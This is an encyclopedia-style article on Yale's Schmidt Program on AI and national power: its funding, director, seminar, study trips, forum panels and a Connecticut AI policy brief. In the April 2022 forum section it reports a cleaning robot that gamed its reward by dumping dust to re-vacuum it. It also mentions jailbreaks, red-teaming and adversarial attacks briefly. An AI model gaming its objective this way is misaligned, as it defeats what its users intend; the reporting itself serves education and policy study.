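# Yale's Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power

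## The gift, the founding and the people in charge

The Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power is a teaching and research program at Yale University's Jackson School of Global Affairs. It covers how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect relations between states, and it brings law and policy students together with science and engineering students. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, funded it with a $15.3 million gift that became public in December 2021. As of December 2025, its director was Edward (Ted) Wittenstein, a former intelligence professional and diplomat.

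### The gift

In February 2022 the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News, reported the sum and described the program as a new initiative of International Security Studies (ISS), the Yale body for work on security and diplomatic history. The technology ethicist Wendell Wallach (2022) gave the same figure that month in *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex*, an article opposing the gift.

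The Schmidts' gift was middling by the school's standards. It was a little under a third of the $50 million that John and Susan Jackson had originally given to create the school's predecessor, the Jackson Institute for Global Affairs. By December 2021, Yale was also close to the end of a campaign to raise $200 million for the school's endowment.

No published account of the gift specifies its term or whether it is an endowment. A $15.3 million endowment with a 5 percent annual payout would provide about $765,000 a year indefinitely, while the same sum spent over five years would provide about $3 million a year.

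### ISS and the new school

The gift came in the middle of a reorganization. The Jackson Institute had opened in 2010, and most of its teachers were professors from other Yale departments. In 2019 Yale said that it would turn the institute into a full school in 2022 if it could raise the $200 million. The institute also began to take in other parts of the university. Security Magazine's *Yale to launch new International Leadership Center* reported in May 2021 that ISS would be one of them, and ISS joined that October, according to CT by the Numbers' *First New School to Launch at Yale in Four Decades*. The Schmidt gift followed two months later, and the program began inside ISS.

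In January 2022, Yale's president, Peter Salovey, announced that the university had raised the money to turn the Jackson Institute into the Jackson School. The Yale Daily News article on the announcement, *University reaches fundraising target, announces fall 2022 opening of Jackson School*, describes the Schmidt Program as the institute's most recent addition. The institute became the Jackson School on July 1, 2022, making it Yale's first new professional school since the School of Management in 1976.

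The program is best dated to December 2021, which is when the donors say they established it, according to an early 2022 statement from Schmidt Futures, their philanthropic organization. Some writers date it to 2022, probably because the Jackson School, which it belongs to, opened that year, about six months after the program began. The program also co-sponsored the Yale Cyber Leadership Forum, a conference on the law, technology and policy of cybersecurity, in February 2022.

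The change from institute to school affected both the degree and the faculty, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *School of Global Affairs will launch this fall*. The institute had awarded a master of arts through Yale's Graduate School. The new school would have its own two-year master of public policy, for 35 to 40 students a year, and would build up a tenure-track faculty of about 30. Students could combine the degree with one from the schools of law, management, environment or public health.

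That last feature matters most to a program that depends on students crossing between schools. James Levinsohn, who had run the institute since 2010 and became the school's first dean, argued that it gave Yale an advantage over its main rivals, Harvard and Princeton. He said that students at Harvard's school of government, the Kennedy School, do not always find it easy to take courses in law or business, and that Princeton is better integrated but lacks Yale's range of professional schools. Levinsohn was recruiting for his own school at the time and offered no enrollment figures to support the comparison.

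He also wanted people from the policy world to teach whole courses, while other schools tend to invite them for a single afternoon talk. Wittenstein, who came to teaching from government, is one such teacher.

### What the program is for

Schmidt Futures devoted half a sentence of its announcement to the program's purpose, which is to encourage the study of AI "through an interdisciplinary lens," a description that would fit almost any university program on AI. *Defending Against AI-Powered Threats from Cyberspace* (2025), a notice from the think tank American Security Project for a panel discussion on which Wittenstein was a speaker, is more specific. It describes the program's subject as AI's potential "to alter fundamental building blocks of world order."

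World order here means the settled arrangements between states: who can threaten whom, what each knows about the others, and which rules they accept in war. The notice doesn't list the building blocks. Wittenstein came closer to listing them in *Global Challenges, Global Solutions*, an undated interview with The Politic, a Yale student magazine. He mentioned GPT-4, so the interview took place in 2023 or later.

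One of Wittenstein's examples is Microsoft's "red team," which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. The findings would be just as useful to an attacker, so a government that watches a rival do the same research cannot easily tell whether the rival is repairing its own systems or preparing to break into someone else's. Wittenstein thought this ambiguity makes for a "volatile international system." Scholars of international relations have long called the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to its neighbors, who respond in kind.

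Weapons were another. An autonomous weapon might in theory spare civilians by telling them from soldiers better than a person can. A government with other aims could use the same ability to target a school or a hospital. Wittenstein also doubted that having a human decide when to fire was much of a safeguard. If AI has supplied the imagery, the facial and voice recognition and the location, and the person has no time or means to question any of it, it may hardly matter whether the person or the machine decides.

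He also said that information about the war in Ukraine that anyone can now read on a phone would have reached him fifteen years earlier only through imagery analysis and field reports in a closed compartment. He added that much of the expertise on the risks of AI is in private companies, so government analysts need relationships there.

In the same interview, Wittenstein described AI as dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and as "value neutral," with responsibility falling on developers and users. The second claim is harder to defend than the first because, in his own example of the trigger, the system's design determines how much a well-meaning user can question.

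The "national power" in the program's title is a state's capacity to get its way with other states by military, economic, technological or diplomatic means. Going by its full title, the program's question is roughly which states gain that capacity from AI, which lose it, and what they then do to one another. Wallach took the choice of "power" over "cooperation" or "security" as a sign of the program's ideological orientation. The phrase does put the state and its advantage at the center, but it doesn't determine how the subject is taught, and the examples above are at least as much about shared danger as about winning.

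Wittenstein told The Politic that he wants to teach policy students "technical fluency", that is, enough understanding of how a technology works to judge policy about it. He also wants technical students to see why their research matters to governments. An early result was a weekly workshop on digital ethics, which the program developed with Luciano Floridi, the founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center.

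### The director

Wittenstein was a technically minded undergraduate with little interest in global affairs until the attacks of September 11, 2001. He told The Politic that he then found a technical background useful for questions about nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber weapons. After graduating from Yale College in 2004, he became a policy analyst for a federal commission on how well US intelligence agencies could judge other countries' weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush had created it after American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq held such weapons. Wittenstein then worked at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and at the State Department, before earning a law degree from Yale in 2012. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, also lists the Defense Department among his earlier employers.

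His first senior post at Yale was at the Johnson Center for the Study of American Diplomacy. Aspen Institute's *Edward Wittenstein*, a speaker's profile, describes him as the center's first executive director and traces its founding to Henry Kissinger's donation of his papers to Yale. Kissinger later wrote a book about AI with Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Kissinger therefore links the donor and the director, but no published account of the gift traces it to the Johnson Center.

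Wittenstein's titles have changed often enough to cause confusion. The latest two come from event notices, one from the American Security Project and one from YaleSF. The YaleSF notice, *Tech & Global Affairs* (2024), is an invitation to an evening with the program's faculty and students in San Francisco in January 2025.

| Date | Posts at Yale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Lecturer in Global Affairs; Executive Director of the Johnson Center | ChinaFile |
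| February 2022 | Executive director of ISS | Wallach |
| February 2022 | Director of ISS; lecturer at the Jackson Institute | Yale Daily News |
| 2023 or later | Lecturer in Global Affairs; Executive Director of the Johnson Center; oversees ISS, including the Schmidt Program | The Politic |
| January 2025 | Schmidt Program Director; "Yale Professor" | YaleSF |
| December 2025 | Senior Lecturer in Global Affairs; Director of the Schmidt Program; Co-Director of the Johnson Center and of the Yale Cyber Leadership Forum; visiting faculty fellow at Yale Law School's Center for Global Legal Challenges | American Security Project |

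Few of these really conflict. The two ISS titles from February 2022 plainly refer to one job. "Professor" in the San Francisco invitation looks like a courtesy, since Wittenstein's rank eleven months later was Senior Lecturer. The Schmidt Program's place in his titles did change. At first he ran it as one part of ISS, along with work on diplomatic history, grand strategy and global security. By 2025 his title was director of the Schmidt Program, and the December list of his posts includes no ISS position.

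That list is also the latest dated evidence of who is in charge. It is a year old as of December 2026, and the director may have changed since, though no report of a change has appeared. None of the sources in the table names a deputy, manager or other staff member.

### Its place in the school, and the Blue Center

ISS continued after the school opened. In 2023 the school took over a house at 46 Hillhouse Avenue, mainly for the offices and activities of ISS, which Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson School of Global Affairs* column called a research hub. But by 2024 the school listed the Schmidt Program separately among its centers and initiatives, alongside the Johnson Center, the International Leadership Center and programs on democratic governance, peacebuilding and the environment. American Security Project also called it a "signature" initiative of the Jackson School and did not mention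 ISS. The program seems to have left ISS sometime between 2022 and 2025, without a public announcement.

The unit most easily confused with the Schmidt Program is the Blue Center for Global Strategic Assessment, which the school announced in August 2024. The center has its own leadership and a different donor, Neal Blue, who graduated from Yale in 1957. APSIA's *Jackson School launches Blue Center for Global Strategic Assessment* (2024), a notice from the association of international affairs schools, names Phil Kaplan as the first executive director. Kaplan came from the US Treasury, where he was senior advisor for terrorist financing and financial crimes. The economist Lorenzo Caliendo, the historian David Engerman and the political scientist Jennifer Gandhi oversee the center as its board of faculty directors.

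The Schmidt Program and the Blue Center overlap considerably in subject, and a student interested in AI and espionage could reasonably turn to either. According to APSIA, the Blue Center takes "a broad view of the elements of national power," with research on national defense, diplomacy, intelligence and international economic relations. Kaplan spoke of how states use new technologies and data to compete. Casey King, a senior lecturer at the school who works on AI, expected the center to play a central part in a transformation in data analysis for policy.

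The main difference between the two is that the Schmidt Program starts from a technology and studies its effects on states, while the Blue Center starts from the instruments of statecraft, of which technology is one. The Blue Center also funds a wider range of things. Its gift, whose size the school did not give, covers professorships, senior fellows, student fellowships and fixed-length research projects that the center can renew. The former British prime minister Theresa May became its first senior fellow in September 2024. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson School of Global Affairs* column for May and June 2026 reported that by early that year the center was working with NATO's special operations command. The two held a closed session at the Munich Security Conference on Russian "grey-zone" activity, meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war.

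## The class and its study trips

Wittenstein leads the program's central course, a two-term seminar of the same name. In March 2024 the program took students to Beijing, for a dialogue with students from Renmin University, and to Taipei, where they questioned Taiwan's digital minister. In January 2025 students visited AI companies in California.

### The seminar

Yale University lists the seminar, Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power, as GLBL 6610 in the fall and GLBL 6611 in the spring. It meets on Thursday afternoons for just under two hours, with guest scholars and practitioners from across the university. The course description has the same phrase about the "building blocks of world order" as the American Security Project notice, but goes on to list subjects. After an introduction to AI and its current research problems, the class turns to seven areas:

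1. autonomous weapons and how they change war
2. disinformation and its effect on democracy
3. rivalry between the US and China
4. the ethics and safety of AI
5. the governance of AI
6. quantum computing and nanotechnology
7. the development of outer space

A Yale term has about 13 weeks of classes, so the class spends perhaps three meetings a year on each area. In that time a law student could learn why a large quantum computer would threaten today's encryption, but not how to build one. The program uses "technical fluency" to mean roughly this level of understanding.

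The listing gives no academic year. In the matching undergraduate list, Yale University's *Global Affairs (GLBL)*, the description of one fall course mentions protests that ousted the leaders of Nepal and Madagascar. Those took place in September and October 2025, so the current listings are most likely for 2026–27. An apparently older edition of the graduate list describes the AI seminar in exactly the same words. The listing doesn't include the readings, which may have changed a good deal since then.

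It also does not give an admission rule or any prerequisites. The Brady-Johnson Program in Grand Strategy, another Yale program that sent students on the 2024 trip, admits students by application only and took 22 of more than 170 applicants for 2025, according to Yale Alumni Magazine.

Wittenstein described some of the class discussion to The Politic. He thinks that nobody can define AI, because a computer scientist, a cognitive scientist, an ethicist and a lawyer would each give a different answer. He remembers people calling Microsoft Excel AI because it could add up a column by itself. The class discusses whether human cells programmed as computers would be artificial or biological, and why a machine's intelligence should be measured against a person's at all. Wittenstein's example was a machine that beats people at a complex game but fails at first-grade math. The math part is now out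 of date, but the question still applies because a machine can be far better than a person at one task and worse at another.

These questions matter in practice to lawyers because a statute or treaty that regulates "artificial intelligence" has to define it. A definition based on human ability could fail to cover a system that is dangerous in a way no human is.

In the same interview, Wittenstein distinguished ethics from safety, which the syllabus groups together. A company can build a chatbot to refuse illegal or hateful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, called "jailbreaks." In his view, the ethical rules matter, and safety engineering protects them from subversion. A policy student who learned only about the rules would know what to demand of a company but not whether its product would comply.

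### Who is in the room

In Taipei, Wittenstein told his hosts that many of the program's science and engineering students want to learn law, policy and business ethics, just as its policy students need technical fluency.

A second course, Topics in Computer Science and Global Affairs, approaches the same problem from the technical side. Wittenstein teaches it with Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, and their two departments offer it jointly. It covers "socio-technical" problems, which better technology alone cannot solve, such as ransomware, cyber espionage and the theft of intellectual property. Good backups limit the damage from a ransomware attack, for example, but a gang can keep attacking if its home government won't arrest its members. The course is meant to prepare graduate students quickly to do research. Some background in cryptography, networks and databases helps, but Yale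 doesn't require it.

The group's mix in practice is harder to establish. The best evidence is a transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry, *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, in which students introduced themselves before asking questions. Four undergraduates and three master's students spoke, and all but one named a field or program. One was studying computer science, another combined global affairs with statistics, and most of the rest were in global affairs or public policy. None mentioned law school. These students leaned toward policy, but the people who speak up at a meeting are a poor sample of a delegation. The program also reaches the business school, since an MBA student from it worked on an AI policy brief for Connecticut in 2025.

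The seminar appears only in the graduate list, so it is unclear how the undergraduates came to join the trip. They may have enrolled in the seminar anyway or joined the trip through Grand Strategy, most of whose students are undergraduates.

### The dialogue with Renmin University

The exchange with Renmin began with two online rounds in April 2023. Wittenstein chaired it with Wu Di, an assistant professor of international studies at Renmin. According to Renmin University of China (2023), six students from each side gave talks, smaller groups discussed them, and professors then responded. Yale's commentators included the Cold War historian John Gaddis, the roboticist Brian Scassellati, the quantum physicist Steven Girvin and Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia.

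Renmin published reflections from nine of its students, and most are polite and general. Liu Bo, an undergraduate in history and politics, was more specific. Liu wrote that the students first discussed how the two countries differ, including in their security concerns and in whether they prefer general AI or narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. They then discussed problems both countries face, such as autonomous weapons and the use of AI in strategic decisions, and suggested ways to cooperate. Liu did not say which country preferred which kind of AI, or what the students suggested.

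The third round, in March 2024, was the first in person. It brought together 21 Yale students, 26 Renmin students and 15 teachers from the two universities, according to Renmin University of China's *Yale University Students Visited RUC* (2024). The students stayed in fixed groups while the teachers rotated among them and, by Renmin's account, left the discussion to the students. Renmin reported that both sides were surprised by how many challenges the two countries share. A few days later, Odd Arne Westad, the historian who directed ISS, called it "a very open discussion."

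Both descriptions come from organizers, and neither mentions any disagreement. Yale students could still learn a lot from hearing how Chinese students their age frame the problem, which is hard to get from policy papers. But the Chinese students may not have spoken freely, because their university organized and publicized the event, which would have given them a reason to stay close to official positions.

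### Taipei

Most of the delegation went straight from Beijing to Taiwan. They met Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, on March 13, according to archive.tw's *Conversation with Yale University delegation* (2024). Westad thought the order of the visits was right, because students could compare two very different societies and their approaches to the same technologies. He introduced the visitors as a joint group under ISS and called the Schmidt Program one of ISS's key programs, so the program was still part of ISS in March 2024.

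The faculty had more government experience than those in most university delegations. Andrew Makridis had just retired after 38 years in the US government, and David Rank had been an American diplomat for about 30 years, with six assignments in Taiwan and mainland China. Karman Lucero, of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, studies how China controls information.

Taiwan had held a presidential election two months earlier, and Wittenstein asked Tang what the US, with its own election coming, could learn about disinformation. Tang's main answer was "prebunking," or warning people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it. For instance, Tang had once made a deepfake of Tang's own likeness and published it with an explanation of how to make one. Before the 2024 election, the ministry expected rumors based on the claim that democracy leads only to chaos, and it prepared the public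 for that claim without trying to guess the particular rumors. One rumor was that the CIA had printed ballots in invisible ink.

Tang also didn't want government to judge content. In Tang's view, officials can look at who is behind a message and how they are behaving, for example whether a foreign state is running a network of accounts, but journalists and fact-checkers should decide whether the message is true. Much of Taiwan's fact-checking goes through Cofacts, a volunteer project where anyone can flag a suspicious message and others add context. In Tang's experience, a government that does its own debunking alienates more and more people.

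An undergraduate asked what happens when prebunking misses something. When that happens, the ministry tries to respond within two hours, in two formats such as a picture and a short video, each with fewer than 200 characters of text. Tang still counted this as prebunking, since most people would see the ministry's clarification before they saw the rumor. That stretches the term, because a minister's office that answers a particular rumor is debunking it, however quickly and humorously, and is judging content.

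Tang said that the approach had worked. According to Tang, a viral TikTok video about miscounted votes "just died down" after the election, and polarization fell, but Tang gave no figures for either claim. Polarization might have fallen even without prebunking. Tang also said that all three candidates had taken much the same line on relations with China, whereas earlier elections had set two polarizing candidates against each other.

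A student of global affairs and statistics asked whether generative AI is one more step in online deception or something different in kind. Tang thought it was different in kind. In Taiwan, which has 20 national languages, a swindler used to need fluency in a language and its culture to cheat the people who spoke it. Generative AI removes that requirement. Tang did not think that limiting access to advanced chips would help, because Tang's own email-drafting model ran on a laptop and scammers don't need accuracy. A fact-checking tool has to be right about 95 percent of the time to be useful, while a scammer's model only has to produce thousands of fake people who seem real.

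Tang's remedy was to verify the sender. Taiwan was moving to require digital signatures, which prove cryptographically who is behind a message, on investment advertisements on platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. If a platform left up an advertisement that the government had reported as fraudulent, and someone lost $1 million to it, the platform would owe the $1 million. Government text messages about matters such as utility bills already came from a single number, 111. Rank had asked how Taiwan tests its defenses before election day. Part of the answer was that the government builds them against everyday fraud, then uses them against foreign interference when an election approaches.

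The computer science student, who had worked on open-source software for deep learning, asked about the future of open research now that so much of the leading work happens inside private companies. Tang said that the companies hold back their strongest models mostly because they fear misuse, and proposed separating defensive from offensive research and publishing the defensive part. Tang's examples of work that is safe to share were methods for steering a model's behavior, which add nothing to its underlying capability.

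That answer is hard to reconcile with Tang's warning to the statistics student that as models become easier to steer, they become equally easy to steer toward bullying and polarization. If so, steering methods are dual use too, and Tang's distinction between defense and offense doesn't place them clearly on either side. Nobody raised this in the meeting. A mixed class ought to be good at catching such problems, since it takes some knowledge of how developers train these models to notice this one and some knowledge of policy to see why it matters.

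Claudia Wilson, a public policy student, recalled President Clinton's remark that censoring the internet in China would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall. Wilson asked how the Chinese government would try to regulate AI, and what AI would do to Chinese society. Tang said that a language model loaded with the archives of Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, could fit on a USB stick and get past the censors, but doubted that such tools would start a protest movement. Tang thought the gap between the official story that only autocracy keeps people safe and how the country was doing was a greater threat to the censors. Tang largely left the question about regulation unanswered.

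Near the end, Westad asked whether efforts to counter disinformation could themselves become a problem if a government's idea of disinformation narrowed what people see. Tang replied that the ministry had resisted takedowns and shutdowns for this reason, and had tried to leave later generations free to choose their own responses. Tang was the only person from Taiwan who spoke at the meeting, so the students did not hear how an opposition politician would have answered.

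A Yale delegation also visited the chipmakers TSMC and MediaTek that month, and on March 15 it went to National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to discuss AI and data science. *Yale Delegation Visits the College of Computer Science, NYCU* (杜, 2024), which reports this in the university's newsletter, does not name the Schmidt Program, but this was very likely the same group, given the dates.

### Silicon Valley

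The next known trip was to California. YaleSF announced that in January 2025 the class would visit leading AI and technology companies in Silicon Valley and San Francisco and discuss what AI means for statecraft. Students and faculty were to meet alumni at a law firm's office in San Francisco on the evening of January 9. The notice doesn't name the companies, and because it was published before the trip, it describes only the plan.

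The trip follows from Wittenstein's view that much of the expertise on AI's risks is in private companies. Students can ask engineers directly what a system does and how they test it. But a company that hosts a class chooses what to show it, and some students may later want to work there. No published account describes a trip by the class after January 2025.

There is very little evidence of what students gain from the class and its trips. The Yale Jackson School of Global Affairs' *graduate admissions viewbook* describes the most detailed case, that of Wilson, who came to Yale with a commerce degree and three years at Boston Consulting Group in Melbourne. Wilson took the second term of the seminar and a course on disinformation, joined the Renmin dialogue, and after graduating in 2024 became a senior policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy in Washington. The program hopes for careers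 like this, but the school picked the example for a brochure, and a student who chose those courses may have been heading for AI policy anyway. Tests of students' technical fluency at the start and end of the year would be more informative, but the program doesn't appear to have published any.

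## Public events, fellowships, research and policy work

The Schmidt Program co-sponsored the 2022 Yale Cyber Leadership Forum, its best-documented public event, which consisted of three mornings of panels on AI and national security. It has also brought outside speakers to campus and helped set up a weekly workshop on digital ethics. In January 2025, two of its students worked on a School of Management team that advised Connecticut's governor on AI regulation. Very little research under the program's own name is public.

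### The Cyber Leadership Forum

The forum is older than the program. Oona Hathaway, who directs Yale Law School's Center for Global Legal Challenges, called it Wittenstein's "brainchild." *Bridging the Divide* (Hathaway, Kilovaty and Wittenstein, 2018) reported on a two-day meeting that April about the law, technology and business of cybersecurity. The 2022 forum kept the title "Bridging the Divide" but covered the national security implications of AI. The program's contribution of money or planning is not public. Wittenstein ran both the forum and the program, so the co-sponsorship may have meant little more than a new subject for an existing conference.

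The sessions took place on February 18, March 4 and April 1, and the public could watch on Zoom. Every panelist at the first session came from Yale. Hathaway told the Yale Daily News that this was partly because of pandemic travel restrictions and partly because so many people at Yale were working on the subject.

At the start of that session, two Yale computer scientists, Nisheeth Vishnoi and Joan Feigenbaum, disagreed over whether AI is anything new. Vishnoi thought the field had made great progress in ten years, but that its systems were still so brittle that a change to a stop sign too small for a person to notice could keep a self-driving car from recognizing the sign. Feigenbaum attributed most of what people call AI's effects on society to automation and computers, and doubted that AI would outperform human intelligence. Vishnoi called it a myth that there is nothing intelligent about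 AI, and argued that regulating this kind of intelligence requires understanding it. Feigenbaum answered that much of the intelligence belongs to the people who design the algorithms.

They were partly arguing about different things. A system's intelligence could come entirely from its designers, and it could still do things no earlier software could. Feigenbaum's doubt about AI outperforming people is out of date for a growing number of tasks, but the point about automation still matters for policy. If a bank's AI turns down the wrong loan applicants, the harm is much the same as when an older scoring formula did so, and existing lending law may be enough. The altered stop sign is a stranger failure, and older law may not cover it well.

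Feigenbaum and Vishnoi agreed more about laws that ignore how technology works. Feigenbaum warned that forcing companies to give the police access to encrypted messages would make encryption less secure overall. Vishnoi cited the "right to be forgotten," which lets people have their data deleted. This right is hard to apply to machine learning because deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

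The second panel was about regulation and international cooperation. Anat Lior, then a fellow at Yale Law School, contrasted the European Union's move toward a single framework for AI with the more fragmented and lenient approach in the United States, where people feared that rules would slow innovation. Wendell Wallach, whose article opposing the Schmidt gift came out the same month, said that countries had no effective way to cooperate on emerging technologies. Wallach ranked these technologies with climate change as the most destabilizing forces of the time.

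Nathaniel Raymond, a lecturer in international affairs who works with the Red Cross, discussed the November 2021 hack of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The US State Department called for accountability, but governments issued no joint statement that humanitarian data deserves the same protection as humanitarian buildings and vehicles. Raymond saw this as a lack of norms more than a problem of technology. The case suits a program on relations between states because governments could agree on such a norm without new technology.

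The March session was on disinformation and democracy. A notice on Democratic Decay, a website about threats to democracy, listed the session's questions, including how governments could counter disinformation without restricting free speech. Westad asked Audrey Tang much the same question in Taipei two years later. There seems to be no public account of what the March panelists said.

The April session dealt largely with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users intend, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale Cyber Leadership Forum hosts discussion on AI ethics and safety* (2022). Andi Peng, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a cleaning robot trained to vacuum up as much dust as possible. It learned to dump the dust out and vacuum it up again. Brian Christian, who wrote a book on alignment, argued that the problem gets worse as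 models improve. He gave the example of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes a programmer's code by predicting what is likely to come next. In buggy code that is often another bug, so Copilot tends to add more, and improving its predictions can make it less helpful.

Christian also discussed software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had found a one-sentence rule that predicts another arrest for men under 20, for people under 23 with two prior arrests, and for anyone with three or more. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that many states use. If that is right, a state would lose almost no accuracy by switching to a rule that defendants can read and challenge. Some defendants have been unable to see the data behind their own scores.

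Scott Shapiro, a Yale professor of law and philosophy, saw AI in the courtroom as a new version of an old question about how much discretion to give judges, since a person would always make the final decision. In a later interview with The Politic, Wittenstein, who moderated the other panel that day, doubted that having a person make the final decision offers much protection in war. Judges have more time to decide than soldiers do, but that helps little if the company that made the system keeps its workings secret.

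As reported, the April session had little to do with national security. The main exception was Elena Kvochko of the software company SAP, who said that more than 90 percent of data breaches start with a phishing email.

There is no known announcement or report of a later forum through 2026. Wittenstein still had the title of co-director in December 2025, so the forum may have continued with less publicity, or Wittenstein may have kept the title after it ended.

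### The ethics workshop and outside speakers

The weekly Digital Ethics Workshop with Luciano Floridi covers both ethics and safety engineering, which Wittenstein distinguished in his interview with The Politic. One reason for a joint workshop is that philosophers are most useful for choosing an AI system's rules, while building in and protecting those rules is mostly engineering. There is almost no public record of the workshop's speakers, attendance or papers, and it is unclear whether it still meets.

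The day before that interview, the program hosted Ram Kumar, who ran the Microsoft red team that Wittenstein cited as an example of ambiguous defensive research. Kumar works on adversarial machine learning, which includes attacks like the one on Vishnoi's stop sign.

On December 17, 2025, Wittenstein took part in a public discussion of attackers' use of AI with Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The American Security Project, which hosted the discussion, summarized it in *Event Recap*. It published four takeaways without attributing them to either speaker, so they are not necessarily Wittenstein's views.

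One takeaway was that hackers working for the Chinese state now use AI in ways that make it harder to tell espionage from crime or cyber warfare. Another was that China keeps its attacks below the level that would bring a military response, helped by the growing number of American systems in the cloud, US openness about its cyber policy, and a very broad American definition of "critical infrastructure." Presumably, a rival can stay just short of a line that Washington has announced, and the "critical infrastructure" label deters less when it covers so much that the US cannot treat every intrusion as an act of war.

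The other two takeaways, both about competition, were that the US could "win the AI race with China" without giving up strong ethics, and that it should spread affordable AI around the world. This is more adversarial than the program's exchange with Renmin University, but the wording comes from a Washington think tank's summary of its own event.

### Scholars and research

Lior, from the 2022 panel, is the only research affiliate whom a public source ties to the program by name. *Prof Anat Lior*, an undated staff page from the research institute LawAI, lists Lior as an assistant professor of law at Drexel University and an "AI Schmidt-affiliated Scholar" with the Jackson School. Lior works on liability for AI, quantum computing policy and how insurance applies to new technologies. The page doesn't give the length of the affiliation or mention any funding.

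No research grants, publication series or faculty projects in the program's name appear to be public. The 2018 forum report is not a program publication, since it came out more than three years before the program began.

### The Connecticut brief

Connecticut was debating AI law before Yale students became involved. State Senator James Maroney's first AI bill, on the state government's use of AI, became law in 2023. His 2024 bill would have put duties on companies. It passed the Senate, but House Speaker Matt Ritter declined to call a vote after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to the nonprofit news site CT Mirror (2025).

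That December, Lamont asked Jeffrey Sonnenfeld for help. Sonnenfeld had founded the Chief Executive Leadership Institute at Yale's School of Management, where Lamont earned his MBA. GovTech's *Yale Students Advise Connecticut Governor on State AI Policy* gives the fullest account of what followed, although it wrongly states that the whole legislature passed the 2024 bill. Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques, a research fellow at the institute, interviewed students and chose about six, who worked through winter break.

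A School of Management team produced the brief. The Schmidt Program's connection to it was two team members whom Yale Alumni Magazine identified as students in the program. Dan Kent, a public policy student at the Jackson School, compared the AI laws of other states. Delia Reyes, an MBA student, reviewed earlier research and past bills for best practices. The students also helped interview business leaders.

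On January 24, 2025, the team gave a 50-slide presentation to Governor Lamont and his cabinet. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School of Management* (2025) describes the research as help for legislators, but the audience was the governor's side in his dispute with the Senate.

The team found that state legislatures had considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed 113. Only two of those regulated AI in general. The team concluded that AI is not a separate industry but a technology that existing industries use, and that existing law should mostly govern it. Nine days after the briefing, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *CT needs genuine intelligence about artificial intelligence policy*, made the case in the Hartford Courant. They had four main proposals:

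1. The attorney general should explain how existing law applies to AI, especially the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's broad consumer protection law.
2. Legislators should pass narrow laws where there are obvious gaps, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.
3. A task force of executives, investors, officials and academics should develop rules for particular sectors.
4. A non-governmental organization should run a "sandbox," a program in which companies can test higher-risk uses of AI.

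The op-ed also opposed new disclosure and audit requirements, on the grounds that they would drive companies to other states. It is unclear how much of this came from the students.

Sonnenfeld and Henriques quoted an investor who said that one could usually replace the word "AI" with "technology." This is close to Feigenbaum's position at the forum, but an investor in technology has an interest in light regulation. The argument also has a gap, because existing law protects people who know they have something to complain about, and a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. This is the best argument for the disclosures the op-ed opposed.

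Lamont's bill, SB 1249, went to committee on February 6, thirteen days after the briefing, which GovTech took as a sign that he had listened. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis SB 1249* (2025) shows some overlap. The bill called for a sandbox plan and generally barred companies from avoiding liability by blaming an AI system, with a large exception for companies that had told customers they were dealing with generative AI. Maroney's rival bill, SB 2, also had a sandbox, so the team probably wasn't the only source of that idea.

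The committee approved SB 1249, *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence*, by 20 votes to 1. The last action in the Connecticut General Assembly's official bill history is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on April 9, 2025.

SB 2 got further. Craven's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (2025) reported that it passed the Senate 32–4 on May 14 after supporters removed the most controversial sections. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) lists the provisions on reasonable care and general-purpose AI among those removed. Companies would still have had to tell people when AI was a substantial factor in decisions such as those about jobs or loans, and let them correct errors in their data. Lamont threatened another veto, and the House again did not vote. His chief innovation officer, Dan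 O'Keefe, thought it was too early for a state with 1 percent of the country's population to go first.

A broader AI law, Public Act 26-15, finally passed in 2026. Lamont announced that he had signed it on June 2 (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The table compares the three measures with the op-ed's advice.

| Advice in the op-ed | SB 1249 (governor, 2025) | SB 2 (as the Senate passed it, 2025) | Public Act 26-15 (2026) |
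|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | Using AI is generally no defense | Violations count as unfair trade practices | Many violations count as unfair trade practices; using AI is no defense to job discrimination claims |
| Avoid new disclosure duties | No general duty | Notices to consumers about AI and major decisions | Notices to job applicants, employees and chatbot users |
| Sandbox run outside government | State agency to write a plan | State agency to write a plan | State agency to write a plan |
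| Outcome | No recorded floor vote | No House vote | Became law |

Two of the op-ed's other ideas also came about. The 2025 budget bill made it a crime to share synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. In February 2026, Attorney General William Tong published a memorandum on how existing law applies to AI (EPIC, *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI*, 2026). No public evidence links either step to the Yale team, and Massachusetts had issued similar guidance before the students started work.

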